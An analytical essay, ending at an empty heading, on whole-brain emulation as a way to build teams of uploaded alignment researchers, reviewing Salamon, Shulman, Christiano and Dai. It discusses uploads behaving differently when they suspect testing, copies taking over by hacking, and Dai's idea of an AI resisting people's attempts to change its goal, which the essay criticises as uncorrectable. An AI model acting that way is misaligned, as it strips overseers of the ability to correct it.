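# Whole-brain emulation as a route to a team of AI-capable minds, and what would have to be true for it to work

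## What uploading is, and what a team of uploads is supposed to do

Whole-brain emulation is a proposed technology for scanning a brain in fine detail and recreating it as a computer program that behaves as the brain would. An emulation of a particular person is called an upload, and making one is called uploading. Nobody has yet emulated a human brain. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation*, published in May 2026, puts human brain emulation a few decades away, and even the best models of worms and flies capture only part of what those animals do. Most scientists in the field want emulations for basic research and medicine. Some writers on artificial intelligence want them because they hope that a small group of uploaded people, copied many times and running faster than biological brains, could do work that would otherwise fall to advanced AI, above all the research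 on making such AI safe.

### Neurons, synapses and plasticity

A neuron is a cell that takes in signals from other neurons and fires a brief electrical pulse when those signals together are strong enough. It passes the signal on at synapses, junctions where it releases chemicals that excite or inhibit the next cell. The human brain is usually said to have 86 billion neurons, though *Eighty-six billion and counting* (Goriely, 2024) argues that the evidence supports only a range, from 61 to 99 billion. *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?*, a set of interviews with MIT brain researchers from the McGovern Institute, puts the number of connections between them at more than 100 trillion. A connectome is a map of a brain's neurons and the synapses that connect them.

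A connectome shows a brain at one instant, but living brains keep changing. The changes in synapses and neurons through which a brain learns and remembers are called plasticity, and the 2026 memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* sorts them by how long they take. A synapse that has just been active may act more strongly or weakly for up to a few seconds. Longer-lasting changes in strength develop over minutes to hours, and the brain grows and prunes synapses over days to weeks. Engineers usually train an artificial neural network before using it, but a brain learns while it works, so a model without plasticity lacks part of the brain's ordinary operation. Such a model, called a frozen emulation, could react to its surroundings but could not form new memories, and according to the memo it would behave plausibly for seconds or minutes.

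### From a brain to a running program

Sandberg and Bostrom's *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008) worked the idea out technically. The roadmap grew from a two-day workshop at Oxford in May 2007, where the Future of Humanity Institute brought together specialists in neuroscience, brain scanning, computing and nanotechnology. It divided the task into three capabilities: scanning a brain, translating the scan into a software model, and simulating that model on a computer. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues' *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) surveyed the field again and gave more weight to records of what neurons do while the animal is alive, which a scan of dead tissue cannot supply.

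Scanning a brain for uploading currently destroys it. Technicians preserve the brain's structure with chemicals, remove the brain and cut it into slices a few tens of nanometres thick (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre). They image each slice with an electron microscope, which can show single synapses. Software then aligns the images and traces each neuron from slice to slice, and human proofreaders correct the places where it has split one neuron or merged two. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a human brain scanned at this resolution would fill at least two zettabytes, or two billion terabytes. Ordinary medical scanners don't harm the patient, but their resolution is far too low to show individual neurons. With current methods, a person must therefore have died before being scanned or die in the process.

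Electron microscopes show shapes but very little chemistry. They do not reveal, for example, which receptor proteins sit at a synapse, although these help determine how strongly it acts. Expansion microscopy can show the chemistry along with the wiring. Researchers swell the tissue in a gel so that light microscopes can resolve the synapses, and they stain particular proteins with fluorescent labels. The tissue can swell to as much as twenty times its normal size, according to Schons in *Building Brains on a Computer*.

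To turn the images into a working model, software has to identify each cell's type, find its synapses, and estimate the numbers that describe its behaviour, such as the strength of a connection or the time a neuron needs before it can fire again. Each neuron then becomes a set of equations. In the simplest kind of model, integrate-and-fire, the neuron adds up its incoming signals and fires when the total crosses a threshold. More detailed models also track the channels through which charged atoms cross the cell's membrane, and may divide one neuron into several compartments. Schons estimates that even a single model neuron with a few synapses has hundreds or more adjustable numbers, and that a detailed one often has millions.

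In a small animal, researchers can set many of these numbers by recording the neurons' activity before scanning the same brain. They cannot do this in humans, and Zanichelli and colleagues expect cell-by-cell recording of whole mammalian brains to remain extremely hard for the foreseeable future. A human emulation would therefore rely on general rules, learned from small animals, for inferring what a neuron does from its shape, connections and chemistry.

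The finished model then needs something to perceive and something to act on. Sandberg and Bostrom cited work from 1966 suggesting that a lack of sensation or movement impairs thinking and perception within days. Their design therefore links three programs in a loop. The brain model sends signals to its muscles, a simulated body turns these into movement, and a simulated environment works out the results and returns sights, sounds and touches through the body to the brain. A robot could replace the virtual body. For early tests, the environment need only be about as good as a computer game. For an upload's long-term mental health, they thought it might have to be hard or impossible to tell from reality, but they estimated that even this would take a tiny fraction of the computing power that the brain model required.

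Part of a person's learned control of movement resides in the spinal cord, so scanning only the brain would lose it. Sandberg and Bostrom suggested that an upload with a generic spinal cord might adapt, but only after what would feel like months of rehabilitation, during which its simulated body would be more or less paralysed. Scanning the cord as well would avoid this and add almost no work, because the cord has only about 13.5 million neurons. In virtual surroundings, whoever runs the computer also decides what the upload sees, whom it can talk to and how fast its time passes.

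### Copying a brain without understanding it

The roadmap depends on the premise that one can copy a brain by understanding its parts, without understanding the whole. On this view, engineers need a complete inventory of the components and the local rules by which each one changes. The word "emulation" comes from computing, where a programmer can make a new machine behave like an old one by reproducing the workings of its processor and memory. The new machine can then run the old one's programs, including those the programmer has never studied. Sandberg and Bostrom expected the same of brains. If rhythmic firing across many neurons turns out to matter for thought, a correct model of the neurons will produce the rhythm, whether or not anyone knew to look for it. They acknowledged that engineers still need some idea of how the brain functions to know which data to collect and whether the result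 is right.

Uploading assumes that details below some level do not matter, which Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation. One can predict what a computer chip will calculate by following its logic and ignoring the individual currents, but nobody can predict the large movements of a turbulent fluid without modelling the small ones. Sandberg and Bostrom concede that whole-brain emulation is infeasible if brains resemble turbulent fluids in this respect. In an informal poll at the 2007 workshop, participants roughly agreed that the right level of detail lay somewhere between networks of firing neurons and the concentrations of chemicals inside those neurons, though a couple thought early emulations might have to go down to the arrangement of proteins.

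Scale separation is one of several assumptions that Sandberg and Bostrom set out so that experiments could test them. Another is that a computer can calculate everything in the brain that affects behaviour. Scientists must also be able to understand the smallest parts they model well enough to simulate them accurately, and it must be possible to build a computer that can run the resulting model. Finally, reproducing the brain and some parts of the body must be enough.

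An emulation in this sense is more than a good imitation. Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the difference with a large language model (a program that learns statistical patterns from text) trained on someone's diary. The model might reproduce the diarist's style and opinions very well. But a diary contains far too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain, and if asked about a childhood event the diary never mentions, the model would probably invent an answer. An emulation would have the memory or report that it had none.

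Emulations could also succeed to different degrees. A generic human emulation would show the full range of human behaviour and learning without reproducing any particular person. An individual emulation would keep most of one person's memories and skills. A more demanding standard is that the upload can fill a particular social role, such as a job, or, at the limit, that people who knew the original cannot tell the two apart. Sandberg and Bostrom thought that none of these levels required strong metaphysical assumptions, and they set aside the questions of whether an upload would be conscious and whether it would be the same person. A generic emulation would not be enough for a team of trusted researchers, because people trust particular individuals. But Schons expects the first human emulations to be generic, since their makers will almost certainly have to pool data from many brains.

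### The team

Alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what its makers or users intend. The case for a team of uploads starts from the worry that developers will build AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches people across nearly all cognitive work) before anyone has solved that problem. One response is to slow AI development, and another is to make alignment research more productive. The 2023 online dialogue *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, about a plan by the researcher David Dalrymple, describes uploading as a third response, which is to keep the alignment researchers as they are and "simply" run them faster.

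The plan is to upload a few people whose ability and judgement the organisers trust. Since an upload is a program, the organisers can copy it onto as many computers as they can afford and move it to faster machines. The speed-up is the ratio of the time an upload experiences to the time that passes outside. At a speed-up of one hundred, each copy would get a century of working time in a calendar year. The organisers can also keep a saved state, a copy of the upload stored at one moment, and restart from it later. They might use one from a morning when the person was rested and thinking clearly. The team of uploads would study alignment, monitor less trustworthy AI systems, or design a safe AGI.

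In other versions of the scenario, the uploads provide judgement more than research. A few uploaded people would spend a very long subjective time thinking about what humanity ought to want, and their conclusions would guide a powerful AI or determine its goals. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* mentions such uses, a long period of reflection and a "ground-truth" for human values, but treats them as longer-term matters and focuses on whether uploads could reduce the risk while AGI is arriving.

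Both versions appeal because a copied human starts with human values. In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk on joint work with Carl Shulman, Salamon called uploads "a relatively known quantity compared to AIs". She argued that a designed mind could have an enormous range of goals, most of which would be fatal to people if something powerful enough pursued them. An AGI designer has to find one of the relatively few that are safe. Uploading a decent person avoids this problem because the person's concern for others is copied along with their memories and skills, so nobody has to define it first. Salamon added that having human values "has its downsides as well", and showed a picture of marching soldiers.

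This advantage follows from the premise that engineers can copy a brain without understanding it, but the same premise creates a difficulty. Engineers who did not know how a brain holds its values could not inspect the program to see whether those values had survived the copying, so they would have to judge by what the upload said and did.

An upload with perfectly copied values could still turn against the people who made it. *Alignment as uploading with more steps* offers a fast emulation of a person as proof that a more capable mind can, in principle, be almost perfectly aligned with a less capable one, but notes that the copy might scheme against the original if the original mistreated it. Mistreating uploads would also be wrong in itself if they are moral patients, beings whose interests matter for their own sake. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*,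 hold that acceptable AI development has to avoid both building unaligned systems that threaten humanity and mistreating systems that deserve moral consideration.

The roadmap's assumptions concern whether anyone can emulate a brain at all. A team of uploads that does the work its proponents want from it needs a good deal more than that, and the scenario rests on eight assumptions:

1. An upload matches the original person closely enough in thought, mood and character that whatever made the person able and trustworthy carries over.
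2. Uploads can learn, so that they remember yesterday's work and can carry a line of research through years of experienced time.
3. Computers can run enough uploads, at a great enough speed-up and a low enough cost, to achieve more than ordinary researchers would.
4. The first uploads arrive before AGI, or soon enough after it for their work to make a difference.
5. Uploads stay calm and mentally well through long periods of confined and unusual life.
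6. A group of uploads reasons soundly, even when many of its members are copies of the same person and share the same blind spots.
7. Uploads stay loyal to the purpose they agreed to, without value drift, that is, without coming to care about things they would not have endorsed beforehand.
8. It is morally permissible to make uploads, and to copy, pause, restart and confine them as the plan requires.

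## Salamon and Shulman's proposal: a research team of copied people

In 2011 Anna Salamon argued at AGI-11, a conference on artificial general intelligence, that uploading people first might make AGI's arrival safer. AGI-11's *Schedule* (2011) lists her talk on 4 August, in a workshop on the ethics of advanced AGI. Her collaborator Carl Shulman spoke next. Both worked at the Singularity Institute, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI (2014) released the video and transcript in January 2014.

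### A stage on the way to AGI

Salamon described whole-brain emulation as "not a stable state". If human researchers can design AGI, uploaded researchers can design it faster, so a world with uploads will also develop AGI unless research stops for good. The uploads might also change. Salamon compared the brain to "spaghetti code", a program too tangled to improve one part at a time. But evolution improved brains by trying variations, and engineers could do the same with software, then copy any version that worked to every computer they had. The copies of one person might also take over, by economic means or by hacking.

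She held that the present is unstable too. She thought it can end in human extinction, totalitarianism, or an intelligence explosion (a rapid run of AI systems, each designing a more capable successor) that people either control or fail to control. A world with uploads can end in the same ways. She cared about whether the good outcomes become more likely if uploads come first, and she thought they probably do.

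Part of Salamon's case is that we already know a good deal about people. In the abstract for her talk, *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?*, she notes that organisers could use existing psychology to choose whom to upload, and could design institutions that reward uploads for behaving well, all before the technology exists. Nobody can prepare in the same way for an AGI whose design is still unknown. Fast copies could then monitor later, less humanlike AI systems. The abstract also mentions an informal poll at a 2009 workshop, in which the vast majority of participants thought emulation would allow a safer route to AGI. The workshop took place at the Singularity Summit, whose audience was not a representative sample.

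### From four years to four thousand

Salamon's most memorable figure comes from her discussion of arms races. Two projects racing to build AGI both have a motive to skimp on safety, because caution costs time. A project with a secure lead can afford to be careful, and uploads would stretch the lead. She took the atomic bomb as her example, which the United States had four years before the next country. Suppose a project with a similar lead gets uploads first and has enough computers to run them at a thousand times human speed:

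4 years of lead × 1,000 = 4,000 years of experienced time

Each copy would get the four thousand years, so a team of a hundred would have 400,000 person-years. For a problem whose steps must be done one after another, though, the team would still have only four thousand years.

The calculation works only if the four years start when the uploads begin work. A project that is four years ahead but needs three of them to get its first upload working properly has one year left to multiply. The project must also avoid losing its lead to theft. An upload is a file, and a rival that stole the files would need only computers to catch up. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, expected the incentive to pirate emulations to be greater than for any existing software, because they would do so much of the economy's work.

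The thousandfold speed-up depends on which technology matures last. Salamon listed three inputs to emulation (hardware, brain imaging and computational neuroscience) and thought neuroscience was the most likely bottleneck. In that case, computers would get cheaper for years while neuroscience caught up, and the first uploads would have plenty of fast machines to run on. If hardware is the bottleneck, the first uploads will be few and slow. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that a speed-up of about five times is achievable, which would give uploads twenty subjective years in four calendar years.

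Speeding up the uploads does not speed up anything outside them. At a thousandfold speed-up, a computation that takes a day of outside time lasts almost three years for the uploads, and a month-long one lasts 83 years. In four years the team could run 48 month-long experiments one after another, the same number as an ordinary team. Salamon counted the relative slowness of computers as an advantage. Uploads would speed up as computers did, so the AI programs they were studying would not keep getting faster from their point of view and would be easier to keep track of. She adds in her abstract that when thinking is abundant relative to computing power, researchers have reason to replace brute force with theoretical understanding. A team of mathematicians might therefore get something like the full four thousand years of work. But much of today's alignment research consists of training models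 and observing what they do, and a team doing that work would spend most of its extra time waiting.

The figure also depends on people remaining good researchers for as long as the project lasts. Hanson (2016), in *The Age of Em*, an economist's book about a society of emulations, argues that brains become inflexible as they adapt to particular surroundings, so an emulation can no longer compete with younger ones after a few subjective centuries. In MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Q&A with Robin Hanson*, he puts the useful career at perhaps one subjective century. On that estimate, four thousand years is forty successive careers. These are guesses, since no one has observed a mind of either age, but the brain has never had to work for more than about a century.

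### Restarting from a saved state

Salamon said that if an upload no longer feels as it did at its most productive, the organisers can "reboot from disk", restoring it from a saved state. This seems to deal with both tiredness and change. She joked that Big Brother could use the same method to keep a person's goals fixed.

Shulman had worked out the procedure a year earlier. The organisers regularly save each upload's state and later pick the moment when it was working best. For each short task, they start a copy from that moment, delete it when the task is done, and give its computing power to a fresh copy for the next task. Human output varies with fatigue, distraction and boredom, and stops during sleep, so Shulman thought the method might multiply productivity several times. He limited the claim to tasks that take less than about an hour, and acknowledged that the method would delete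 enormous numbers of short-lived emulations. Hanson, who calls a copy that lasts a working day or less a "spur", similarly expects spurs to cut costs by a factor of two or three.

A factor of three is small compared with a thousandfold speed-up, so the stronger reason for restarting uploads is emotional stability. A restart returns the whole upload to the saved moment, including its mood, energy and loyalties. This comes closer to guaranteeing calm than anything else in the proposal, but only at the start of each session. An upload restarted from the same good morning can still be frightened or angry an hour later, perhaps because it has just read that eighty years have passed since the morning it remembers, and the organisers can't change that by restarting it again.

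Restarting an upload preserves its faults along with its virtues. If the scan or the model has left it slightly paranoid, every copy will begin slightly paranoid. Shulman (2012), in *Could we use untrustworthy human brain emulations to make trustworthy ones?*, wrote that it would be "reassuring" if the first widely deployed emulations were mentally stable, loyal and humane, though his title implies that they might not be. The organisers therefore need a way to assess the character of the upload before they copy it.

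### Testing and coordinating the copies

Shulman's 2010 paper is mainly about what he calls superorganisms, groups of related emulations whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims. His account of how these groups would form includes a method for deciding whether to trust a saved state.

All copies made from one saved state would start with the same motives and loyalties. Testers could put a copy in a staged situation, such as one where it could steal something unobserved, and monitor both its behaviour and its software. They could then delete it and try another situation on a new copy, which would have no memory of the first test. After thousands of these tests, they would know far more about the upload than any employer knows about a job candidate, and their findings would apply to every copy when it starts.

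An upload may guess that it is being tested, which would make the test less informative. Hanson expects emulations to agree to spend some time in simulations that they cannot tell from reality, and to suspect that they are in one whenever their situation is unusual. He thinks this would make them especially loyal and reliable then, which would help if the situation were real. But testers care most about unusual situations, such as an opportunity to seize power, and in these they would mostly see how the upload behaves when it suspects that it is being watched. The results would be a poor guide to how it would behave in a real situation where it felt sure that nobody was watching.

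Organisers could use copies to improve the team as well as to test it. Shulman suggests teaching thousands or millions of copies by different methods, using the best performers as the template for the next generation, and deleting the rest. He also considers altering the software to imitate the effects of drugs, neurosurgery or genetic changes. He expects most of those experiments to leave the emulation cognitively impaired or mentally ill, but a few to produce improvements that the organisers could copy.

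The plan requires people who would accept being deleted. Shulman looks for them among those who agree with the philosopher Derek Parfit that what matters in survival is psychological connection, whatever body or machine carries it. He cites a 2009 survey that asked philosophers about a machine that destroys a person's body and builds a functionally identical one elsewhere. More than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that the person survives, and slightly fewer thought that the person dies. Shulman concedes that the survey question concerned a person's own successor, whereas a deleted upload often leaves behind only sibling copies that did not experience its last few hours. Others might accept deletion for the sake of the cause, as a soldier accepts death.

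Groups of such copies could help rival states trust each other. In Shulman's example, two states agree to restrict a dangerous technology and send joint teams of uploads to inspect each other's territory. The teams run inside a program that protects them from tampering and whose code anyone can read. They may send only short public messages, which leave little room for hidden information, and they regularly return to their saved states, forgetting what they saw, so they cannot carry military secrets home.

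Robin Hanson, in *Shulman On Superorgs*, thought that Shulman had overestimated the benefits of shared values. People with identical aims can still coordinate badly, and ordinary contracts and property rights would secure most of the same gains with fewer drawbacks. Copies could even agree to the terms of their lives before anyone created them. He also pointed out that evolution and culture have already shaped human minds for loyal teamwork over a long time. Pushing them further would probably weaken some other trait, and he suggested mental agility. That would be a serious loss for a research team, which needs members who can tell their colleagues when they are wrong.

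### What a restart forgets

A restart throws away whatever the upload learned during the session. The next session therefore has to begin with reading notes about what earlier sessions did. If a session lasts H hours and the handover takes h hours, the useful share of the session is

(H − h) / H

Half an hour of reading leaves 94 per cent of an eight-hour session for work, and two hours of reading leaves 75 per cent. In a one-hour session, the kind Shulman had in mind, half an hour of reading leaves only half the time.

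The handover will also take longer as the project grows. If each hour of useful work adds one minute of notes for the next session to read (an invented figure), an upload working in eight-hour sessions fares as follows.

| Useful work done so far | Handover | Useful share of the next session |
|---|---|---|
| 60 hours | 1 hour | 88% |
| 120 hours | 2 hours | 75% |
| 240 hours | 4 hours | 50% |
| 360 hours | 6 hours | 25% |
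| 480 hours | 8 hours | 0% |

On these numbers, the project cannot exceed 480 hours of useful work, or sixty eight-hour days, however many sessions the organisers run. It would reach 99 per cent of that limit after about 275 sessions. At a thousandfold speed-up, those sessions would take a little over two hours of outside time if run back to back, and the project would achieve almost nothing more in the rest of its four-year lead.

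The ceiling equals H divided by the reading time that each hour of work adds, so halving the length of the notes doubles the work that can build on them. But to reach Salamon's figure, the uploads would have to fit four thousand years of research into a two-hour handover, which leaves less than two seconds of reading for each year's work.

They could avoid some of the reading by dividing the work, so that they need to know only about one piece in each session. Ought's *Factored Cognition*, which studied this approach, starts from a thought experiment close to the restarted upload. A person has fifteen minutes to answer a question but can delegate up to a hundred tasks to fast copies, who also have fifteen minutes each and can delegate in turn. Such a tree of copies could do far more than one person, but it is much less clear that it could answer a question in an unfamiliar branch of physics,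 where fifteen minutes is too short to learn what the question means.

Ought also tried a version with real people, which Goldhaber and Evans describe in *Solving math problems by relay*. Between September and November 2018, 103 volunteer programmers worked in relay on mathematical programming puzzles. Each had ten minutes with a puzzle before passing the code and a shared document of notes to someone new to the puzzle. A player working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per puzzle. The teams started 40 puzzles and solved four in 48 hours of total work. In one chain of 41 players, a one-line bug remained at the end because nobody could find it in ten minutes.

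One participant recalled ten-page documents that had no clear next step and sometimes took the whole ten minutes to read. The same participant made the most progress when an earlier player had left a self-contained job, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. Goldhaber and Evans did not rigorously compare the relay with solo work, and they thought practised teams might do better. Uploads would have further advantages, since each would read notes by someone who thinks exactly as it does and could work for far longer than ten minutes at a time. The experiment can't tell us how much time uploads would lose, but it does show how a team loses time. Dividing the work helps only after someone has found the right pieces, and the bug remained because finding it required understanding the whole program.

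Software agents now work under a similar constraint. Anthropic describes a system in which one AI agent breaks a product specification into a list of features, and another builds them one at a time, leaving written material for the next session. Later versions produced complete applications over several hours. But these agents have a specification of what to build before they start. Researchers trying to find out what would make an AGI safe have to discover their tasks as they go, and much of what they know along the way is hunches they can't yet write down.

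For longer jobs, Shulman proposes taking new snapshots. The upload first learns what the task requires, then the organisers save it again and make their short-lived copies from the new state. If it studies for 100 hours and a thousand copies then work for an hour each, the team gets 1,000 hours of work from a person who has aged by only 100. This helps with work that many copies can do side by side, but the copies can still pass on their discoveries only as notes. Hanson observed that there may be no easy way to merge copies into one mind once they have adapted to different tasks, and that a single version good at the average task may be much worse at each particular one. For the team to build on a discovery with full understanding, an upload has to study it, remember it and become the next snapshot.

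Months or years of new experience have made that upload a different person from the one the testers approved, so the organisers must test it again. They can choose the steadiest of several candidates for each new snapshot, which may slow the change, but each snapshot will still be older and more experienced than the last.

The same formula applies to whole careers. Suppose the organisers restart a young researcher once a century and allow ten years to master what earlier careers discovered. With H at 100 years and h at 10, the useful share is 90 per cent. Human science already works in roughly this way, with each generation learning from books what the last one found. But restarting offers no protection against value drift during the 100 years between restarts. Longer sessions preserve more of the work but give the person more time to change. Four thousand years of cumulative research would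 need uploads that remember, so the organisers would need some way to keep them calm and loyal other than returning them to the saved state.

### Salamon's own doubts

Salamon compared the most controlled version of her team to a panopticon, a prison in which guards can watch every inmate. The organisers would test uploads repeatedly, restart them and fit them into carefully designed roles, which would make the group's behaviour more predictable than any individual's. She said moral objections might prevent this, but thought some advantages would remain. Uploads might take a longer view because they could live indefinitely, and they would already have seen one radical technological change, so they might take the next one seriously. But without the testing and restarting, the team would lose much of the predictability that made uploads look safer.

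Competition worried her too. She cited an essay by Nick Bostrom about a world in which people can engineer the skills a job requires separately from the human traits that normally accompany them. In Shulman's account, owners would go on copying emulations until wages fell to the cost of running them. Any emulation slightly less productive than its rivals could then no longer pay for its own computing. If some alteration raised output at the risk of insanity or changed values, competitors might all have to adopt it. He thought superorganisms could prevent this by forming a single authority strong enough to regulate everyone, but that the same power could sustain "an appalling and permanent totalitarianism". A lone project with a secure lead would escape the competition for a while, so the safety of the uploads' values and the four thousand years both depend on that lead.

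The last of these worries concerns enhancement. Uploads could in principle make themselves more capable by altering their own brains, but Salamon said that "once you start editing, the brains can become inhuman fast". A team that needed to become smarter than its original members would therefore lose some of the familiarity that led its organisers to choose uploads.

Salamon was least certain that anyone could make uploads arrive first, because better hardware, brain imaging and neuroscience would also help people build brain-like AI. She therefore concluded only that accelerating brain research as a step towards AGI was "at least worth investigating".

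## Christiano's and Dai's proposals: people deliberating in ideal conditions

Organisers could control an upload's surroundings and let it remember everything, instead of restarting it from a saved state. The aim would be for a person who starts out decent and sensible to stay that way through a very long period of thought. Paul Christiano and Wei Dai, who both write on AI safety, each proposed a version of this in which uploads would think about what people ought to want, and an AI would take its goal from their answer.

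Nick Bostrom calls the general approach indirect normativity. The reference entry *Indirect normativity* describes it as specifying an AI's values indirectly, for instance as whatever a rational agent would value under idealised conditions. *On the limits of idealized values* illustrates the appeal with Alfred, who wants his new puppy to be happy but would stop caring about it in this way if he knew it was an unconscious robot made by mischievous aliens. An AI that served his present wishes would keep pampering the robot, while one that served the wishes he would have if he knew the facts would leave it alone.

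### A deliberation that nobody has to run

Christiano, in *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012), tried to define such a goal exactly. The definition starts from detailed recordings of one person's brain and picks out H, the simplest mathematical model that accounts for them. Finding H would mean searching through an astronomical number of candidates, but the definition only has to specify what the search would find. H can use T, an idealised computer. In the discussion under *formalizing value extrapolation*, his announcement of the essay, Christiano said that a version of Python with unlimited memory would do. H works with T for as long as it needs, then reports a number, U. The AI's goal is to make U as large as possible.

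The AI is told to raise a number that a fixed calculation determines, but that number can still depend on how the AI behaves. The deliberators have unlimited computing power, so they can simulate a world like ours with the AI in it, see what the AI does, and report a high number only if they approve. An AI that understood this would try to behave as they wished. One commenter described the arrangement as a trade, in which the AI makes our world a good one and the deliberators give it a high score in return.

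The AI does not have to run the deliberation. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* compares U to the number of primes below 2^(2^100), which is easy to define and hopeless to count. Mathematicians can still estimate it, because the number of primes below a large number x is roughly

x / ln x

where ln is the natural logarithm. For an x of this size, the estimate is wrong by only about one part in 10^30. Christiano hoped that an AI could form sound beliefs about U in a similar way. It should not need to simulate centuries of thought to conclude that the deliberators would condemn torture. The estimate for primes rests on a theorem, though, and no theorem says where centuries of moral reflection lead. The AI's guesses would be most reliable where people already agree, and on those questions nobody needs the deliberation.

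Christiano did not consider this an adequate way to control AI. He claimed only that, as far as he knew, it was the first precisely specified goal to pass a "not terrible" bar, meaning that an AI pursuing it without restrictions would not obviously have terrible consequences. In *formalizing value extrapolation* he added that nobody would want to run an AI with these values, but that a precise proposal lets critics make precise objections.

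Because nobody runs the deliberation, it does not have to be fast or cheap, uploading does not have to arrive before AGI, and nobody has to confine or delete an upload. The proposal therefore avoids several assumptions that a working team of uploads depends on. It still needs a model that matches the person and can learn, and deliberators who stay calm, reason well and keep their values for far longer than anyone has lived. It also gives up Shulman's safeguard of watching copies in staged situations before trusting them, because a deliberation that exists only as a definition cannot be observed.

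### What the AI would have to work out

A commenter on *formalizing value extrapolation* used a variant of the definition to test the idea that the AI could reason about U. In the variant, the designers replace the brain recordings with a cryptographic hash, a short code from which nobody can feasibly recover the original data. The definition then begins with a brute-force search for the recordings that match the code. U is the same number as before, and the designers still know that torture probably lowers it, but an AI that had only the formal definition could not learn this.

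Christiano replied that the AI would have more than the definition to work with. It could notice that people predict one another well and borrow their methods, or it could ask them. The commenter doubted that an early AI could build a usable model of a person, or that people could explain "torture" to it when they did not know how to define the word formally. These doubts are weaker for AI systems trained on human writing, which can predict what people will say about torture without a brain scan. Those systems would still have to connect that knowledge to an abstract definition of a number. Christiano later listed as a basic concern that an AI might be able to acquire power but unable to reason about U.

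An AI that could not estimate U might try to calculate it. Commenters worried that it would turn everything within reach into computers to do so, and that nothing in its goal would make it spare people in the meantime. One of them replied that an AI clever enough to take over the world for the deliberators' sake could also work out that it should do so without destroying anything. That reply assumes the AI can already estimate roughly what the deliberators want, which is the ability in doubt.

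### Dai's sheltered group

Wei Dai's version, from 2018, begins by arguing that AI designers should not assume people are safe. A machine-learning system trained on one kind of data can fail on another, a problem called distributional shift, and Dai thinks human instincts fail in the same way. He imagines a player who discovers that creatures that seem sentient have accidentally evolved in a computer game. The player has to decide whether it is acceptable to shut the game down, whether saving it first makes a difference, and whether it matters that identical creatures live in other copies. Nobody has reliable instincts about these questions, and leaving the game running is not automatically safe either, because it could waste resources that would do more good elsewhere.

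Dai would remedy this by idealising the conditions. A group of emulated people would live together in a familiar, safe and supportive virtual environment. They would be spared situations their instincts had not prepared them for, and powerful agents in the physical world could not manipulate them. He expects people in these conditions to be safer than actual people.

An AI could then have a terminal goal (one it pursues for its own sake) that refers to the group's reflective equilibrium, the position its members would reach once their principles no longer conflicted with their judgements about particular cases. Dai thought this impractical on its own because it would take too much computing. His hybrid adds a hint that, for now, the AI can serve the terminal goal by learning from actual people, for example by imitating them or inferring their values from what they do and say. If those people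 later became corrupt, the AI might by then be powerful enough to stop relying on them and work out directly what the idealised group would want.

A reader who summarised the proposal for a newsletter took this to mean that the AI would switch once actual people met new situations and began to contradict one another. Dai disagreed, because everyone might be corrupted in the same direction, leaving no contradictions to notice. He wanted the AI to start estimating the idealised group's views as soon as it could. Even before then, he thought it should protect itself against actual people and resist all their attempts to change its terminal goal.

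This is the riskiest part of the hybrid. When an AI overrules people because it has worked out what an imaginary group would say, it looks to them just like an AI that has gone wrong. If the designers described the group badly, or the AI misjudged its views, nobody could correct the mistake, because the AI would treat any attempt to do so as a sign of corruption.

### What the idealised conditions contribute

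The two authors make different assumptions about the people and their setting.

| | Christiano, 2012 | Dai, 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Who deliberates | One person, who can create others | A group of emulated people |
| Setting | An unlimited computer, on which the person can build any surroundings | Familiar, safe and supportive from the start |
| Company | Copies of the person, emulations of others, or people from simulated Earths | The other members of the group |
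| Outside influence | None, because the calculation takes no input | No manipulators from the physical world |
| Length | Until the person's views have settled | Until reflective equilibrium |
| The AI's guide in the meantime | Its own estimate of U | What it learns from actual people |

The unlimited computer removes every deadline, but it doesn't keep the person steady and may unsettle them, since waking up alone beside an infinitely powerful machine is about as unfamiliar a situation as anyone could face. Dai's environment removes the strangeness, but the group can't stay among familiar things forever, because it is supposed to settle questions that no one has faced before. Dai answers that the group may broaden its experience once it has worked out how to do so safely, whereas actual people must deal with novelty whether or not they are ready. So the group's control over how fast it encounters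 new things protects it more than familiarity does.

Builders can make a virtual village "familiar" by copying a real one, but calling it "safe" and "supportive" is a prediction about how it will affect its inhabitants over a very long time. Defending the proposal mostly means showing that this prediction is right. Studies of confined crews provide some evidence, though only over months or years. Isolating the group prevents people in the physical world from manipulating it, but its members can still manipulate one another.

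### Deliberators who know that they are hypothetical

Christiano pointed out that a person in his setting would soon realise the situation was hypothetical. He said that in their place he would change his views about how much hypothetical people matter. Vladimir Slepnev raised a similar worry about Dai's group, whose members might decide they were probably in a simulation and so behave differently.

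Dai pointed out that such deliberators might turn against everyone outside. Human values may be partly selfish, and a selfish wish is about whoever has it. If a person wants a long and happy life for themselves, a model of that person will want one for the model, not for the biological original. After enough reflection, the deliberators might direct the AI to value them instead of the people who built it. To do that, the AI would have to actually run them, on computers that the rest of the world could no longer use. Choosing unselfish people would not entirely solve this, because an unselfish person who had concluded that hypothetical people matter might favour the deliberators on principle.

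Christiano later tried to remove the artificial setting. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report on getting AI systems to reveal what they know, sketches a version in which people live in the real world while an AI defends them. These people say which futures they would want, and can pass the decision to later people who know more. Christiano said that ideally the people in this version would be indistinguishable from those who will really exist, so none of them would have reason to suspect that they were there only to define an AI's goal.

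Dai asked how anyone would get an opinion about the present from a person at the end of this chain, who would be busy with their own life. Copying that person into a virtual room and explaining the question would bring back the old problem. Christiano answered that each person would ideally say only what they wanted for their own future, but admitted that this can fail. Later people might regret something in their past, but if they report it, the AI may choose another course of events in which they never exist, so they have a reason to keep quiet. He did not see a clear way to handle this.

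### Shelter and experience

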